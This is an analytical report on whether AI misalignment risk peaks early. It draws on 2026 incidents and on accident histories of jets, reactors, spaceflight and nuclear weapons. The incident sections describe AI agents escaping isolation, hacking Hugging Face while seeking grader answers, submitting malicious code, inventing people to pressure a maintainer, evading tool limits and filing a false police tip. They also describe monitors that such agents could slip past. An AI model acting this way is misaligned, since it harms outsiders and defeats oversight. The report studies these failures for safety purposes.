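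Formal proof avoids sampling, but it guarantees only the statement that somebody wrote down. For Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before the agents started. Nobody has a comparable mathematical statement of what it means for a model not to deceive its users. Proof could still make some safety tools more reliable, such as the software that confines an agent to its own part of a computer, but it can't establish what the agent would do if that software failed to contain it.

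Delaying release gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't help much if the agents keep working. If agents do ten agent-days of work per reviewer each day, and checking takes 30 percent as long as the work, each day's work takes a reviewer three days to check. After a six-week delay (30 working days), the reviewer would have done 30 days of checking and have 60 left. For reviewers to keep up, the company would have to slow down the research as well as the release.

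In August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of AI research, and the human checking it needs, almost unchanged.

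### Whether the limit eases or tightens

There are good reasons to expect human checking to limit research most when AI first automates it. The amount of work jumps before anyone has built the means to check it, and agents still make enough mistakes to need frequent help. Nobody yet knows which AI reviewers to trust with which tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. New review procedures are a small example of such change. The software company studied by He and colleagues started sending some code changes through AI review and automatic approval only late in the study, after the amount of new code had surged.

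The limit could then ease. Agents' success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July, and reviewers could learn from experience which results they can safely leave unchecked. If *c* falls faster than *a* rises, people will be able to check a growing share of the work. This would support the claim that misalignment risk peaks early.

For the limit to ease, though, *c* has to keep falling as long as the agents' output keeps growing. At a hundred agent-days per human day, people could check everything only if checking took no more than 1 percent of the time the work took, and OpenAI's recent pretraining gains suggest that agents will soon do more per day. Bowkis and colleagues expect each piece of work to get harder to check, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and may rely on concepts that people don't have. Chen and colleagues add that some failures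 may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing fixes for them will take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their study. This delay adds to Cotton-Barratt's reasons for expecting capability research to advance faster.

The supply of reviewers might also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior jobs will leave fewer experts to check AI later. This would take years to matter, so if AI goes from automating most research to superintelligence in a year or two, the reviewers will mostly be people who are already qualified today.

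Human checking will probably limit research less in mathematics and much of programming as agents get better at writing proofs and tests, since software can then do more of the checking. It seems more likely to become a tighter limit on judging whether the next model is safe, because the evidence is indirect and hard to combine, and each person will have more of it to read. A company could then have far more alignment research than before but be less able to tell whether it was right, which is one of the main reasons some researchers expect the worst danger to come later.

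## What running the first systems teaches

People also learn about an AI system by running it. Tests cover only what their designers thought to check, so running the system reveals uses that nobody foresaw and failures too rare to appear in a test. Staff also learn which warnings justify stopping work, and they get practice in stopping it.

Some of these failures are very rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Anthropic found three break-ins to real systems, or one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 141,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

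Developers have no operating experience with the first systems that have a new ability. Years of running chatbots teach a company little about agents that can spend days trying to break into a network. In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic took actions nobody had asked for on other people's systems. These incidents happened during tests or internal use, often with safeguards turned off, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things. They still count as operating experience, because the agents' behavior outside the test surprised people, rather than their scores.

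### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a very hard test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that distributes software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately and without internet access. By May 26 one of them had reached the internet. An internal team had noticed both problems by the end of the month, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how important the problems were.

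On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt it by July 8, and agents were back on the internet the same day. OpenAI had responded to an outage and a security fault without realizing that its agents were cooperating.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, 68 days after the first note and six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

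The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and used a small number of accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The investigation found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22 percent of the test (198 of 898). Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Højmark and colleagues had found a similar preoccupation with graders in o3. Here it led agents to attack another company even though doing so could not have improved their scores.

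OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and restricts that work's internet access. It requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

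OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is partly hindsight, because it improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. But it was already using monitors for much of its other work and had not turned them on for these tests. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI could have applied both protections without new research.

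### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident between July 25 and 28, starting four days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The institute gave seven models internet access in 122 runs of a hacking challenge and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

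In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because the institute had no live monitoring designed for these tests. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

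An error in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. The error explains only part of the behavior, since agents did similar things in some runs with correct instructions. The institute also had not told agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The institute's most revealing mistake was not reconsidering the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models. Its staff had operating experience, but with models less likely to use the access in this way.

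The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring, and changed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of the paused tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet, restarting Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack,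 it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They also tested eight models on 100 new simulated challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
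|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

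Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but their reasons mostly differed. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to succeed, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for not attacking. Even so, no attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, and at that rate a company running enough agents could see many attacks.

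The rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, which looks like a lesson learned within months, but Mythos 5.1 still often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, where the attack was already under way. Of the seven models Järviniemi and colleagues compared in that replay, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the institute can't confidently attribute their improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of its runs.

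Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought the targets were real. But a model's belief that nothing is real provides little protection, because the belief can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer wasn't real, but the maintainer was.

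### Anthropic's agents on real websites

The third set of incidents was less serious but took longer to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or access restriction, or evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

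On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

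The spam marking prevented harm but may also have helped the mistake go unnoticed, since nobody at the police department had reason to complain. An organization that waits for complaints will miss such cases, so it has to search its own records. Developers can't limit that search to their most capable systems, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly on tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved, began changing its training and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

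The company had already missed a more serious warning. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the search that found the three break-ins to real systems, which Anthropic made public nine days later. The search missed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR to review. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

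Developers can learn from an early failure before much harm is done, but only if somebody notices it. If Anthropic had found the January incident at once, it could have looked for the same mistake in the partner's other tests. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Which lessons apply to the next model

Some fixes should work for almost any model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, so a single mistake was enough to connect a model to the internet. It has since added automatic monitoring that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must now keep the internet off by default, confirm that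 each challenge is solvable and state what is out of bounds.

One rule is that testers should tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. If the second statement turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the websites it reaches are part of the simulation. Probably no one would have thought of this rule before Claude made that mistake.

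A fixed barrier can become outdated as models improve. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but its agents still got out by finding flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic now asks testers to have each new model look for ways out under close supervision before the real test begins. This check should stay useful longer than a fixed barrier because a more capable model will also be better at finding weaknesses, but it relies on the model reporting what it finds.

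Monitoring of written reasoning lies somewhere in between. It would have worked on OpenAI's agents partly because some of them wrote that their actions were unauthorized. But Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's incidents, because the model had convinced itself that its actions were acceptable. A developer could learn from cases like the first that monitoring works and then rely on it in cases like the second, where it would probably fail.

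Anthropic also tried to learn what causes this behavior. It trained a model in 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating, and the resulting model would break out of simulated test systems and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This suggests that repairing flawed training tasks will help future models too, though it doesn't show that those tasks caused the summer's incidents.

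Anthropic already knew about many of these problems. It had described both of the main alignment faults, motivated reasoning and recklessness, in earlier safety documents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The incidents added evidence of how much harm these problems could cause, which made it easier to justify pausing work.

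### Whether experience accumulates or expires

On one reading of these cases, the first systems failed while their failures were still survivable, and developers learned from them with little harm done. The maintainer rejected the code, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and the false tip never reached a detective. Within about three months all three organizations had restricted internet access and added monitoring. Developers also learned from each other, as when Anthropic found its own break-ins because OpenAI had announced one. If later developers start with these protections and with staff who have practiced using them, the risk from each new system should be lower than it would otherwise have been, which would support the early-peak claim.

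On the other reading, experience stops being useful because each jump in capability creates new ways to fail. The UK institute's judgment about internet access was reasonable until models changed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's three models attacked in 0, 7 and 32 percent of the simulated challenges, with the newest attacking most. This was a month after OpenAI published its lessons from Hugging Face, although Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Every new generation would then begin with inexperienced operators, who would have less room for error because the system could do more damage, and some failures of a superintelligence might allow no second attempt.

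So far, the evidence on containment better fits the first reading, while the evidence on the models' own behavior better fits the second. Operators can deny internet access to any model they run, but they can't assume that a new model will respect limits just because the last one did. The newer Claude models may be an exception, if their improvement doesn't depend on recognizing when they are being tested.

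Data on repeat incidents could help settle this. Suppose a new model causes 12 serious incidents per million days of agent work when a company first uses it, and 3 after six months. Its successor should start at about 3 if the lessons carry over, while a start at 12 would mean that most of them did not. Severity matters too, because 3 incidents that each do ten times as much harm are worse than 12 of the old kind.

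Companies would have to classify each incident by whether its cause was already known. Repeated failures from known causes would suggest that an organization was slow to apply what it had learned. A burst of failures from new causes after each release would be stronger evidence for the second reading. Attempts that monitors block should count too, since they provide much more data than successful attacks and do no harm.

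Published incidents are not yet a good basis for such a comparison. The number of incidents can rise just because companies run more agents or search harder, and disclosure dates can mislead. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip in October, but the tip came before any of the summer's fixes, so it doesn't show the problem recurring after them. Companies could correct for better detection by running the same monitor over old and new transcripts. They would also need records from ordinary work, which gives models fewer signs that they are being tested.

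The escape of an OpenAI model on September 20 is a more useful case, because it happened less than four weeks after the company described its new controls. If the model used a gap that those controls should have closed, the repairs were too slow or incomplete. If it used a new gap, the incident is evidence that lessons from one model can be out of date before the next is released.

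## When accidents happen in competitive technology programmes

The AI incidents of 2026 cover only a few months, too short a period to show whether accidents become rarer as operators gain experience. Older technologies have records going back decades. Jet airliners, nuclear reactors, crewed spacecraft and nuclear weapons were all first developed in competition between companies or states, and their builders did not yet know how the machines would fail. If haste and inexperience are the main dangers, accidents in these programmes should cluster near the beginning.

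### Failure rates and failure counts

Many machines fail often when they are new, then rarely for a long period, then often again as their parts wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after the shape of its graph. The early period typically lasts from several weeks to a few months, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. Jones reports in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, that more than two-thirds of systems have early failures and then a constant failure rate, with no wear-out period.

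The bathtub curve describes how often units of one design fail as they age. The early-peak claim is about a series of designs, each more capable than the last, and each new design could start a new curve with its own early period of frequent failures.

The Duane model covers improvement through redesign. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed a regularity in tests where engineers found the cause of each failure, fixed it and carried on testing. If *N* is the number of failures so far and *t* is the total operating time, then

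*N*/*t* = *at*^(−β).

The left-hand side is the cumulative failure rate. The constant *a* sets its level, and β sets how fast it falls. NIST's *Duane plots* puts β between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all such tests, with the low end typical of teams that understand their system poorly. In one example, a system failed eight times in 1,500 hours, an average of one failure every 187 hours. The first failure came after 33 hours. By the end of the test, the model's estimate for the improved system was one failure every 333 hours.

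A falling rate doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. In the following invented example, β is 0.5 and total operating time quadruples every year.

| Year | Hours that year | Total hours so far | Accidents that year | Accidents per 1,000 hours that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 480,000 | 640,000 | 40 | 0.08 |

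By the fourth year, an hour of operation is twelve times as safe as in the first, but there are four times as many accidents because use has grown. If use had stayed at 10,000 hours a year, accidents would have fallen from ten to fewer than three.

More generally, if total use grows by a factor of *k* each year, yearly accidents grow by a factor of *k*^(1−β), so they rise whenever use is growing and β is below 1. Even at 0.6, the top of NIST's range, accidents in the example would eventually rise by about 74 percent a year. Use of AI agents is growing very fast, as OpenAI's research agents more than tripled their running time in under three months. Agents' behavior per hour could improve a great deal while the yearly chance of a catastrophe went up.

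The Duane model may also be too optimistic about how long improvement lasts. Jones examined 14 sets of failure data from military handbooks and a journal article. Nine fit a different pattern, in which the failure rate fell quickly during the first few failures and then stayed constant, typically at 10 to 20 percent of its initial level. In four others, the rate ended at two to five times its initial level. The most frequent faults show up first, so engineers take longer and longer to find the remaining ones.

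### Jet airliners

The British de Havilland Comet, the first pressurized jet airliner, began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952. Exactly a year later one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. On January 10, 1954, another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified everything it could think of that might have caused the crash. Flights resumed on March 23, although nobody knew the cause. On April 8 a third Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people, and the authorities grounded the aircraft indefinitely.

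Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. It burst at the corner of a squarish hatch window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, whereas De Havilland's own test section had lasted 16,000. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the company had earlier pressurized the same test section to twice its normal load, which permanently changed the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue. The company's test therefore overstated how many flights the weaker fuselages in passenger service could withstand.

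De Havilland was competing to be first, but the court of inquiry under Lord Cohen reported in February 1955 that the company had followed what was then good engineering practice and had not been negligent. This makes inexperience, rather than haste, the main explanation for the original flaw. The decision to resume flights in March 1954, before the third crash, looks more like haste. Other manufacturers learned from the Comet. Boeing designed its 707 so that the structure could stop a crack from spreading, and from 1956 British rules required fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

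Aviation's later record is the best evidence in this section that safety tools can catch up. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages, ending in 2025 for the two newer generations and earlier for the two older ones.

| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
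|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that prevent dangerous maneuvers | 0.04 |

Flights rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. At the first generation's accident rate, the 2025 flights would have produced about 86 fatal accidents, but Airbus counted three. Unlike in the invented example, learning outpaced growth, partly because flights took 60 years to increase twentyfold.

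The comparison between generations somewhat overstates the safety gains from the newest aircraft, most of which Airbus built, because training, regulation and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. A ten-year average also hides a bad first year or two. The count for 2025 leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. The airline association IATA uses a broader count. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports that IATA's rate for all accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394.

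Flying became safer even as Boeing and Airbus competed for orders. But rivalry could still cause accidents in a mature industry when a company hurried to update a familiar design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after new software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. A US House committee's investigation, completed in 2020, named pressure to compete with Airbus's latest model among the causes.

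### Nuclear reactors

The five best-known reactor accidents span more than half a century. The table gives the main faults that official investigators found.

| Accident | Investigators | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, October 1957 | Penney inquiry | Operators reheated the reactor too soon and too fast, with inadequate instruments and instructions |
| SL-1, Idaho, January 1961 | US Atomic Energy Commission board | Lifting a single control rod by hand could start a runaway reaction; supervision was weak |
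| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, March 1979 | Kemeny Commission | Poor training, confusing controls and too much confidence in existing safety |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, April 1986 | International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group | In 1986, mainly operators' violations; in 1992, also a dangerous design and poor safety culture |
| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | Japanese parliament's commission | The operator and regulators had failed to prepare for a foreseeable tsunami |

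The Windscale fire comes closest to an accident caused by a race. The reactor made material for nuclear weapons while Britain was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb, and its operators knew little about how energy built up in the graphite core. SL-1, where three men died, was a small prototype reactor for the US Army. Both accidents fit the view that a technology is more dangerous early in its development, but only Windscale involved an urgent race.

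By 1979 the problem had changed. In each of the following three cases, operating experience had produced the relevant warnings, but organizations failed to act on them. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed after the accident at Three Mile Island, described how years without harm to the public had turned a belief in the safety of nuclear plants into a conviction. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was of a kind that had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators. At Chernobyl, Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The Japanese commission found that people had known about the danger and put off dealing with it.

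Whether reactors became safer overall depends partly on which accidents one counts. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) compares two lists. On the longer list, the rate fell from 0.01 accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. On the shorter list, of 16 events, the rate settled at about 0.001 early in the industry's history, with no clear sign of learning after that. The longer list includes 54 American accidents, but would include only about 15 if the United States had the same rate as other countries. Rose and Sweeting cannot tell whether the United States had more accidents or kept better records of them.

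Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assembled a larger set of 174 events and put a cost on each. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped again after Chernobyl. It has since been roughly stable, at an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. This looks like the early part of a bathtub curve followed by its flat middle.

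Accidents per reactor were most frequent early, but most of the damage came late. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most extreme losses became more likely. In the model fitted to the later period, the chance that one of these accidents costs more than *x* times $20 million is *x*^(−0.55), so about 28 percent would cost more than $200 million and 8 percent more than $2 billion. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 events.

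Wheatley and colleagues mention that better control of complex systems often suppresses small failures but leads to occasional very large ones. If AI follows the same pattern, a decline in minor incidents would be little evidence that a catastrophe had become less likely.

Core melts, the most serious reactor accidents, are too rare to reveal a trend by themselves. Rose and Sweeting count four at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one in 3,700, with a 95 percent range from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten in over 19,000 reactor-years, most of them early and many at experimental reactors. Excluding the experimental reactors makes the early period look safer than it was. A similar exclusion would matter for AI because the summer's incidents also happened in tests and internal use.

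Developers' estimates were too optimistic on either count. A major US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, which is outside Rose and Sweeting's range, though theirs covers reactors worldwide. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, found that the accident multiplied their estimate of the following year's risk by ten. One accident could change the estimate this much because there had been so few before it.

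### Crewed spaceflight

In the first four months of 1967, both sides in the race to the Moon lost crews. On January 27 a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. On April 24 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed to open properly.

NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board found that the fatal fire occurred in a sealed cabin filled with pressurized oxygen, with a lot of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and no quick way out. Its findings concerned design, workmanship and planning more than the schedule. NASA had also misjudged the danger because its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without a fatal fire. This mistake was partly due to complacency, even though the program was only six years old.

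Haste is easier to see on the Soviet side. All three earlier attempts to fly a Soyuz without a crew had serious failures, and participants in the program later described strong political pressure to launch Komarov's flight. The official commission traced his death to the parachute system.

Rivalry also kept the two sides from sharing what they knew. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961, and the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge his death until 1986. It is hard to say whether the news would have saved the Apollo crew, since American researchers already knew of other oxygen fires.

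Both sides paused crewed flights despite the race. NASA waited about 20 months before launching a crew in a redesigned Apollo capsule, and the Soviet Union waited about 18 months before another cosmonaut flew in a Soyuz. Each could accept the delay more easily because the other had stopped too, and NASA still landed people on the Moon in 1969. These pauses were far longer than the delays AI companies accepted in 2026, but they came only after fatal accidents.

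The two space shuttle accidents, which each killed seven people, happened long after the Moon race. *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and the company that made the booster had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it. It also blamed pressure to fly more often. *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, on the 113th flight, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had grown used to foam strikes too, and that a deadline for the International Space Station had influenced managers.

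NASA rushed even without a rival because it had set its own deadlines to meet its budget and keep its promises. An AI company with no close competitor might also rush to satisfy investors or customers. This weakens the idea that risk will fall once a race has been won.

The shuttle record also shows that a run of successes can be a poor measure of risk. Looking back around the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA engineers estimated that each early flight had carried roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing the crew, compared with about one in 90 at the end. The first 24 flights all returned safely. If the estimate is right, the programme was most dangerous while it appeared to be succeeding, and the loss of *Columbia* came during a safer period. The early danger was more visible with Soyuz, whose crews died on two of its first ten crewed flights, while more than a hundred later flights had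 no deaths.

### Nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Nineteen happened in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and one after 1968. The stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to about 31,000 in the mid-1960s, so the accident rate per weapon fell much faster than the number of accidents.

The race contributed directly to these accidents. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material, and the air force then ended these flights. Much of the improvement after 1968 came from carrying weapons on fewer dangerous journeys. The danger of these accidents eased even though the contest with the Soviet Union continued for two more decades.

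The weapons also changed. In many of the early accidents, the crew kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb, which made a nuclear explosion impossible. Later designs sealed the core inside the bomb, and thermonuclear bombs were far more powerful. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two bombs went through most of the steps toward detonation. Parker Jones, an engineer at the government's Sandia laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. The accident rate per weapon had already fallen a lot by 1961, but a single accident could do much more harm.

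False alarms of nuclear attack continued for decades after the first weapons were built. In October 1960, the rising Moon triggered a missile warning from a new radar in Greenland. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In a 1981 report, the US government's auditor, the General Accounting Office, blamed poor management of the warning system's computers. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service the year before reported an American launch, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be false. Several of these alarms involved new equipment, so the rivals kept having early failures as they introduced new systems.

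In one case, people became complacent because race pressure had eased. In August 2007, an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without knowing that the warheads were real. A Defense Science Board task force blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War.

### Choosing cases and applying them to AI

A different choice of cases could make the early period look better or worse. Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 are memorable partly because they happened so close together at the height of a race, but the same race also produced 24 crewed flights between 1961 and 1966 with no deaths in flight. Accident rates reduce this problem because they include the successes, but only some technologies have reliable counts of total use. Survivorship also affects the comparison, because a technology that people abandon after an early disaster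 has no later safe period to measure. Airlines had decades to improve jets because the public kept flying after the Comet crashes, whereas passenger airships never recovered from the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937.

Even a clear early peak in accidents wouldn't show that race pressure caused it. In spaceflight, engineers gained experience as the Moon race was ending, so the effects of experience and weaker competition are hard to separate. Aviation is more useful because competition stayed strong while accidents became rarer. It supports the version of the early-peak claim in which risk falls because tools improve, and gives no reason to think that rivalry must ease first.

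The largest difference from AI is that these technologies mostly did not change in kind between accidents. The 707 flew faster and higher than propeller planes, but it obeyed the same aerodynamics as the Comet, so engineers could apply what they had learned from the water tank tests. The second generation of jets arrived 12 years after the first, and the third arrived 16 years after that. A leading AI model may be succeeded within a few months, and its successor may have abilities that nobody has tested. An AI model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, which a fuselage could not do. The Comet's test result was misleading too, but the cause was an accident of metallurgy that investigators could find by testing another fuselage.

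Every accident in these records also left people able to learn from it. After the Naples crash, the authorities could ground every Comet and spend months recovering wreckage from the sea. A superintelligence that escaped human control might not allow an investigation. The bathtub curve and the Duane model both assume that engineers survive each failure and can repair its cause, so neither can estimate the risk of a failure that prevents repair.

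Nuclear war is the nearest historical equivalent, but its record is misleading because, if a false alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no historians left to study it. The absence of such a war since 1945 is some evidence that the yearly risk was not extremely high, but it is also consistent with several narrow escapes.

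## How far law and government lag behind

Britain changed its fatigue-testing rules about two years after the last Comet crash, which was still eight years before the second generation of jets entered service. AI regulators have far less time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on November 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 1 that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly. By mid-November, Epoch AI had already scored GPT-6.2 Astra.

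### Four sources of delay

Before a rule can change how companies handle a new ability, officials have to notice the ability, get the staff and access they need to judge it, pass the rule and enforce it. If this takes *L* months and a new model arrives every *G* months, the rule takes effect about *L*/*G* models late. If *L* is 24 and *G* is 5, the rule is almost five models late.

| Delay | Example | Months | Five-month intervals |
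|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anthropic's first published cryptographic findings (July 2026) to a public warning from the US National Security Agency (December 2026) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Staff and access | The UK AI Security Institute's testing incident (July 2026) to its readiness to resume most paused tests (October 2026) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Passing rules | EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to publication (July 2024) | 39 | 8 |
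| Enforcing rules | EU AI Act, from publication to the first possible fines for developers of general-purpose models (August 2026) | 25 | 5 |

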